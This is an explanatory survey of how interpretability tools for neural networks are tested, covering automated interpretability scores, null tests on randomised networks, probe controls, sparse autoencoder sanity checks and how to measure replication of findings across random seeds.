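# Testing interpretability tools: replication across random seeds and measures of effectiveness

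## What interpretability tools claim and what can go wrong

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like program code. An interpretability tool is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns a statement about its internal workings, such as that one component responds to French text or that about twenty components together carry out addition. People who audit AI systems for unsafe behaviour would like to rely on such statements, but a tool can return a convincing statement that is false, so researchers have started to test the tools themselves.

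### The parts of a network and the tools that describe them

An English reader would complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, performs it. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

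A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. Activations change with the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. Each token has a running total of activations, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the final "to", the stream initially encodes little more than that word. By the last layer, it contains the information the model uses to score "Mary" above "John".

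Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights, called its attention pattern, over that token and the ones before it, and copies information from the tokens with high weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues found three heads that, at the end of the sentence, put high weight on "Mary" and copy the name to the output. They called these Name Mover Heads. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's stream separately, and its units are the network's neurons.

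A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person could name, such as "this name has already appeared". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature's activity both predict the presence of the concept and influence what the model does. Many disputed findings rest only on evidence that the activity predicts the concept.

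A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in a model's activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe to predict, from the residual stream at "to", which name occurred twice. High accuracy would show that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing the concepts in advance. An SAE is a small second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will match one concept (for the Mary sentence, perhaps "a person's name" or "a recipient comes next"). Single neurons seldom match one concept, since many respond to several unrelated things.

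A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", some of these heads detect that the name is a repeat. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the weight that the Name Mover Heads put on "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names. The model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for this kind of agreement between an explanation and the full model.

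Researchers find most circuits through some form of activation patching. They run the model on the Mary sentence, replace one internal activation with the corresponding one from a sentence with other names, and measure how far the preference for "Mary" falls. A large fall indicates that the component carries information about the names. The choice of the second sentence limits what the experiment can show. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simpler pair of prompts. Patching between "the capital of Italy" and "the capital of France" identifies the components that distinguish Rome from Paris, but not those that make the answer a city.

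### The automated interpretability score

An SAE can have millions of dictionary entries, too many for any team to read through. The usual solution comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 was given passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a second call, the model received only the description and some passages, and predicted the neuron's activity on each token. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, so a perfect match scores 1 and a useless description scores about 0. OpenAI scored all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

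Later versions give the scoring model easier questions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier, because an SAE feature rarely fires and a good description should also predict when it doesn't. In their detection test, the scorer judges whether a whole passage makes the feature fire. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked within a passage are the ones on which the feature fires. A description that names the right words but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), this system and OpenAI's dominate current practice, and this one costs about 150 times less.

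The score depends on which passages the describing model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that passages where the feature is most active lead to specific descriptions that fit those passages but miss the rest of the feature's range. Sampling evenly across the range can produce descriptions too vague to mean anything. OpenAI conceded at the time that even a high score may reflect only a correlation that breaks down on unfamiliar text.

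### Reliability and validity

A tool is reliable if it gives the same result when rerun under conditions that should not matter, such as a new random seed, and valid if that result is true of the network. Both terms come from psychological testing theory, and *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applied them to explanations of neural networks. The simplest reliability check for these explanations is to compute the same measure twice for each concept and correlate the results.

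A tool can give the same result every time and still be wrong. For example, a tool might rate the importance of attention heads by removing them and measuring how much the model's performance drops. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%. Repeating the calculation on the same model and sentences will give 5% again, so the tool would consistently rate these heads as having little importance. Yet in the intact model, they push the output towards the correct name more strongly than any other heads do. The drop is small because another group, the Backup Name Mover Heads, starts to copy the name when the Name Mover Heads are removed.

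How to respond when a measure fails depends on whether it lacks reliability or validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) makes this point about measures of social bias, and it also applies to interpretability tools. A measure that is merely unreliable may rest on a sound idea that was badly implemented, while one that is reliable but invalid may be a good measure of something else. For example, the removal test correctly measures how well the model would perform without the heads, but not which heads it uses when all of them are present.

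Reliability and validity are related, though. If two runs produce contradictory statements about the same network, at least one must be wrong, so poor reliability counts against validity. But if the statements differ without contradicting each other, both might be right, because each could describe part of the truth.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish. The paper separates four problems that researchers often lump together as "fragility".

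Estimation error is the most familiar of them. It occurs when a result depends on the seed, prompts or settings of one run, or on a missing statistical correction. Suppose a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads for a correlation with some property of the text, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. About seven heads will pass even if none has anything to do with the property. Estimation error also affects the automated score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices made in building the pipeline. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that a circuit from a single unstable run can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. More data, more runs and ordinary statistical care reduce this kind of error.

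They don't help when the fit is poor, meaning that even the best explanation of the permitted type describes the network badly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. That shows only that one very large dictionary fits badly. A larger one would fit better, but if it kept growing it would eventually have an entry for every data point, which is hardly an explanation. There is also evidence that part of the leftover error is predictable from the original activation, so SAEs may be missing something systematic.

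Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons* works through a minimal case. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. So Y always equals X. Now test candidate circuits in the standard way, by setting everything outside the circuit to 0:

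- The circuit {A} gives Y = X, a perfect score.
- The circuit {B} gives Y = X, a perfect score.
- The circuit {A, B} gives Y = X, a perfect score.

A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B}, the full and correct circuit, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no impartial rule can break the tie. Further experiments can identify the correct circuit. If we hold A at 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Holding B at 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. The right experiments are obvious in this example, but finding them is an unsolved problem in large networks, where backup components may affect the output only on certain inputs.

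The difficulty also arises outside contrived examples. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and many interpretations of a single circuit. The data can also create ambiguity. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that triggers masculine word forms, and test sentences in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. Researchers could not tell from those sentences whether the neuron detects doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would be harmless.

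The remaining failure is a mismatch between the claim and what was measured. Researchers make this mistake with probes when they take the presence of information as proof that the model uses it. The automated score for neuron descriptions is a starker example. OpenAI's test data list each neuron's most strongly activating passages first. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried a rule that ignores the description and predicts activity on the first five passages. The rule scored 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen devised this comparison after the fact, but it shows that a respectable score need not reflect the quality of a description. Using passages cut at random points largely removes the problem. On those passages, the best rule of this sort scored 0.015, while one scoring model reached 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled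 ones.

Closing that loophole does not address a feature's influence on the model, which is the other half of what makes it a feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates. Intervening on the neurons showed little or no causal role for the concepts described.

### Checking without an answer key

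These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a real language model works. Its weights come from training, and no design document exists. The nearest substitute is the published work of human experts, which is an imperfect standard. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, graded an AI research agent against expert accounts of six circuits. One of the agent's disagreements with the experts was about an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. Over 150 passages of ordinary text, that head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the agent had some reason to question the label. The model behind the agent also showed signs of having memorised published findings on at least one task, so its agreement with the experts there proves little.

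The field also has no standard way to evaluate interpretations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that papers score descriptions of neurons with different metrics, often without a theoretical reason for the choice. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), written by statisticians from outside the field, finds no consensus on how to tell whether an interpretation is complete.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. In a null test, they run the whole tool on a system that lacks what they are looking for, such as a network with random weights, and see whether it still produces a finding. This exposes many mismatched claims, though a tool that passes may still describe a real network wrongly. Repeating the analysis with new seeds, data or settings exposes estimation error, but the misleading 5% from the removal test would remain however many times they repeated it.

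Researchers can also test a tool on a model where they already know the correct answer. They set the weights of a small network by hand, or train a model to have a hidden behaviour (a "model organism"), and check whether the tool recovers what they put there. However, these artificial systems may be easier to interpret than naturally trained ones.

The last check is whether the tool is useful, which is separate from whether its claims are true. A useful tool helps a person or an AI agent predict or discover more than they could without it, a gain known as uplift. Sharkey and colleagues consider fair competition against other methods on practical tasks the most demanding standard, and report that interpretability tools have not met it consistently. *The Dead Salmons* cautions that usefulness tests also need null tests and error bars, since a tool can appear to help by chance.

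## Running the tool on a network with nothing to find

The best-known null test comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

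*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between patterns in its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A correction for multiple tests would remove them, but a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

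### The test step by step

The full test on a neural network has four steps:

1. Run the tool on the trained network and record a score for the finding, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Build a network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the same procedure on it, including any step where the researcher picks the best layer or setting. Picking the best of twelve layers in the trained network but testing only one in the random network would make the comparison unfair.
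4. Repeat with more random networks, and count how many score at least as high as the trained one.

If k out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k) / (1 + B). Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few random networks are used. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

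Full randomisation destroys everything that training produced, so if a tool does better on the trained network than on a fully randomised one, that shows only that training contributed something. Researchers can draw more specific conclusions if they keep some of what training produced. Several of the options below keep the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

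| Null | What it destroys | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Everything learned | Training contributed to the finding |
| All layers random, embeddings kept | Learned processing of the input | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | Whatever that block learned | The finding depends on that block |
| Activations rotated at random | The role of individual neurons | The finding depends on particular neurons |
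| Partly trained model | Whatever the model learned later | The finding emerged late in training |
| Random labels for a probe | The link between activations and concept | The probe has not just memorised labels |

Most of these controls take little compute. A random rotation or a single re-randomised block needs at most one extra pass through the model. For circuits, researchers can also use random circuits of the same size.

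### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter most to a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some popular maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to judge whether it explains the classifier.

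The team randomised the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In a second test, the team trained classifiers on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation maps from these classifiers still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

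For other methods, the result depended on how the team measured similarity. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image, still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised many layers. The correlation stayed high when it ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with eight methods, and the methods that leave the gradients unmodified again responded to it.

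In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images had determined the result. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit. A random network may preserve the digit's shape well enough that its map highlights the digit too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect.

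Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from a random network's map. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test is too weak to rank methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass on suitable tasks.

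Their evidence consists of example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The examples don't make its maps of ordinary photographs any more informative. If a map of a bird looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything, it can't show what the network learned about birds.

### Random labels for probes

The usual null test for a probe randomises its labels. A probe that appears to detect parts of speech may simply have memorised that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, rather than using grammatical information. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assign each distinct word a random label and keep it wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. They then train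 the probe on these labels and define its selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with an extra hidden layer, and more selective.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing, but Barez and colleagues take it to mean that researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on something irrelevant. The control also assumes that activations contain no information about random labels, but activations usually identify the word, and the word determines the label. A probe that extracts word identity very well will therefore look unselective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported this problem with a probe that uses a language model and a learned prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By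 Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

One response is to design the random labels to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can't beat this control just by detecting position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on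 a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Probes on random networks

Researchers can randomize the labels to test the probe, or randomize the weights to test whether the network's training matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the formal test to three kinds of published probing result, using 100 random networks for each.

For sentiment, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every probe did much better than random guessing, but at no layer did the trained network differ significantly from the random networks. At a 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

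For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and their lead was much smaller than their lead over the usual baseline of always guessing the most common label. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing credits the network with information that was already in its input.

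The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, an open language model. The team kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. With the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, whereas trained layers improved on it slightly. The trained network was clearly ahead by the final layers, so the finding held, but only as evidence that the trained layers modestly improve on geographic information already in the embeddings.

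### Causal abstraction with a flexible map

Probes can pick up information that the network never uses. Causal abstraction is meant to avoid this problem by intervening on the network. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, then learns a map between the network's activations and that variable. To test the map, the researcher takes the variable's value from one input, inserts it into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

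*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this measure is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm then fits every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any desired output. A flexible map can therefore identify the inputs from their activations and write in whatever activations will produce the answer the algorithm requires, as long as the network preserves its input.

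The proof only shows that such a map exists. To see whether ordinary training finds one, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object task described earlier. Their algorithm's one variable records whether the names follow the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task. In another experiment, with a small random network that compared pairs of inputs, the most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy.

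Two further results suggest how to make the method more informative. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training, so the map had largely memorised names. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Most published work uses linear maps, so it avoids the worst of the problem. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that they too can contribute part of the answer. Restricting the map to linear functions also means assuming that networks encode the relevant information linearly, which causal abstraction alone can't justify.

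### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

The automated interpretability score for SAE features has a different problem, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they used the trained model, the model before training, and two versions with new random weights that matched the average and spread of the trained ones, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

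The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each feature and was then scored by fuzzing, a test of whether it can judge if the right tokens are marked. In the largest Pythia model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which the score separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

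Random networks score well because many of their features each respond to a single word. One feature in an untrained network fired on "trainers", and another on "papers". Such features are easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had many features that covered a variety of words and still matched their descriptions. So the SAEs found something different in the trained models, but the average interpretability score didn't reflect it.

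A random network may still have features to find, because it can inherit them from its input. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero, and D converts them into activations. A random layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions that represent the features but leaves z the same, so an SAE that recovers z from the random layer would be right. Language is sparse in this way, since any particular word is usually absent. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random layers can also make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open whether this effect or inherited sparsity matters more in transformers.

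A random network has no learned computation, but it can contain plenty of real structure. A tool that finds a feature in its activations may therefore be right that the feature exists there. But the same result suggests that finding the feature in a trained network is too weak as evidence that the network learned to compute it.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as these features, and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries.

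They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary entry was above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.) They also measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction of the activations and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.

When all features were equally common, three types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a popular recent design, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK, an older design that allows the same number of active entries for every input, found 99.9% of them.

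In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. In the team's distribution, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct well without learning most of the dictionary.

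These experiments test the tool directly, because the right answer is known. But they cover only one kind of artificial data, in which features occur independently and 3,200 of them share 100 dimensions. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, while the other types again reconstructed the data well but recovered the directions poorly. How far either result applies to language models depends on whether the models' activations are sums of sparse features.

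### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the team turned to a null test in which the model is trained and parts of the SAE are random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each dictionary entry is active, and a decoder, which gives the direction that each entry adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions:

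- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns freely.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each entry becomes active.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Besides explained variance and the automated interpretability score, they used two common tests. Sparse probing picks the single entry that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that entry classifies examples. Causal editing changes entries so that the model's output places Paris in Japan, for example, but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The causal editing score averages success at changing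 the target fact and at preserving the others.

The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. On sparse probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. However, these comparisons take the best baseline for each test. The full results for BatchTopK show that no single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
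|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of the gaps were also statistically significant. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the team made 30 comparisons on each of these measures, with three seeds per version. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs is therefore too strong, though the gaps are small given how much randomness the baselines contain.

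The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest results, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a negligible chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But a decoder direction can represent part of a feature without lining up fully with it. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn about 37 degrees from its starting position, so one that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, about thirty times the typical value for random directions.

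The team's follow-up suggests that these turns matter. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which permits turns of up to about 18 degrees, explained variance was 0.69 and causal editing 0.68. When they froze the same kind of random directions completely, the scores fell to 0.43 and 0.56. Much of the soft-frozen decoder's success on these two measures therefore comes from what it learned within a narrow range, and treating it as a random dictionary is misleading. Korznikov and colleagues interpret the small movements differently. They observed that a normal SAE achieves most of its reconstruction while its directions are still near their starting points, and they hypothesize that SAEs mainly learn to combine nearly random directions efficiently.

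Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend on when an entry is active, which is determined by the encoder. Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, so good scores on these tests don't show that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is a fairer null baseline here, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

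Even a true tie would not show that the trained SAE had failed, because an insensitive score would also produce one. In the Llama results, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of zero and classified concepts at chance, so it had captured nothing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit with no effect never changes the target fact but always preserves the others, so it scores about 0.5 on average. On Llama, the test can therefore barely distinguish a good SAE from a useless one.

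The same ambiguity affects the team's reading of TopK. TopK recovered the most features in the artificial data, yet on Gemma its restricted versions scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial setting. But if the scores can't detect real features, the gap on Gemma would be small whether or not TopK had found them.

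Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and judge the gap between the new design and the baselines separately on each measure.

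## What a replication rate across seeds measures

A researcher who reports that 75% of a tool's findings "replicate across seeds" may have retrained the network, rerun the tool on the same network, or run it on new prompts. These experiments measure different things. The percentage also depends on what the researcher counts as the same finding and how often two findings would match by chance.

### Three kinds of seed

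A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. A program run twice with the same seed normally makes the same random choices, and changing the seed changes those choices.

| Seed | What changes | What stays the same | What disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool seed | The tool's starting weights or random choices | The network and the examples | The tool's answer depends on chance |
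| Data seed | The prompts or examples the tool sees | The network and the tool | The answer depends on the sample |
| Model seed | The network's starting weights and data order | The architecture and training data | The networks may work differently |

Disagreement between tool seeds is the easiest to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. The network never changed, so any difference between the dictionaries had to come from the SAEs.

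*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* varied the data seed by sampling the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, then reran circuit discovery on each. Some prompts appear more than once in such a dataset and others not at all, which imitates collecting a fresh sample of the same kind. Resampling can't show how results would change with other kinds of prompts, so the researchers tested paraphrases and newly generated datasets separately.

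Replication rates across model seeds are harder to interpret, because retraining the network also means rerunning the tool, so a model-seed experiment needs a tool-seed experiment for comparison. Suppose two SAEs trained on the same network share 60% of their features, and SAEs trained on two different networks also share 60%. The 40% that don't match would not be evidence that the networks differ.

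For an SAE, "tool seed" can mean either the starting weights or the order in which it sees the data. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights and fixed the order, whereas a study of "archetypal" SAEs fixed the dictionary's starting weights and varied the order. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable.

Benchmark scores also depend on the random seed used in scoring. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated each test in a popular benchmark five times on a single SAE. Sparse probing scores barely changed, so one run is enough to detect differences of about 0.01. Scores were much noisier on a test of whether removing a few dictionary entries disables only one concept's probe. When few entries were removed, these scores varied by 16 to 39% of their average, so a comparison of two single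 runs would mostly reflect noise.

### Building the rate

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give a simple definition in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's activations, each with 16,384 dictionary entries, and changed only the seed. They took a feature from one run and searched each of the N = 95 other runs for the entry whose decoder direction was most similar. The feature's replication rate is:

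rate = (number of other runs whose best match has a cosine of at least 0.7) / N

The unit compared here is a feature's direction, but it could be an attention head, an edge in a circuit or a written claim. On a fixed network, each head and edge has the same label in every run, so a direct comparison shows whether two runs selected the same one. Features have no natural order, and neither do heads across retrained networks, where head 3 in one network may have the same function as head 7 in another, so both cases need a matching rule.

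Gerasimov and colleagues use the best match for each feature, so several features can share a counterpart. Suppose one SAE has separate features for "often" and "frequently", and another has a single feature for both. The best-match rule could count both as replicated, whereas a one-to-one rule would count only one. Paulo and Belrose use the one-to-one rule, pairing features to make total similarity as high as possible. They count a feature as replicated only if it has the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The choice of rule made little difference when Gerasimov and colleagues tried one-to-one matching, as the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

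A replication rate is a more precise estimate when it is based on more runs. A feature found in 15 of 20 other runs has a rate of 0.75, but its 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is about 0.53 to 0.89. With 95 other runs, the interval around 0.75 narrows to about 0.65 to 0.83. With a single rerun, a feature that reappears has a rate of 1 and an interval from 0.21 to 1, so one successful repeat provides little information about how often that feature would reappear.

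An average over thousands of features is more precise, but it can describe almost none of them. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the mean rate was about 0.75, yet most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost no runs.

Comparisons between conditions also need repeats. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from the same band of inputs overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. A randomly chosen pair from the same band overlapped more than a pair from different bands 65 to 85% of the time, depending on the model, so extracting one circuit per condition would often have given the wrong order. Two to five extractions were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

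### How much agreement chance produces

In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The closest of N random directions to a given direction has a cosine of roughly √(2 ln N / d), where d is the number of dimensions. For 16,384 directions, this formula gives 0.16, slightly above the true average of about 0.14. A match with a cosine of 0.7 is therefore far above chance.

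That calculation assumes the directions are spread evenly, which may be false. Activations often share a large average component, so they point partly the same way. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160m into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average cosine fell to 0.002. Without that correction, dictionaries whose entries stay near the mean will look alike regardless of what they have learned.

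For circuits, suppose two runs each pick k edges at random from a network with E edges. Each edge in one circuit has a k/E chance of being in the other, so the circuits share k²/E edges on average. Together they contain 2k − k²/E different edges. Dividing the first number by the second gives the expected Jaccard overlap:

chance overlap ≈ k / (2E − k)

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Two random circuits of 200 edges would share about one edge, for an overlap of 0.003. But the study's runs selected only 464 different edges in total, and two random draws of 200 from those would overlap by about 0.27. The right baseline is 0.003 for testing whether runs agree on which parts of the network matter at all, and 0.27 for testing whether they agree on which of the 464 edges to include.

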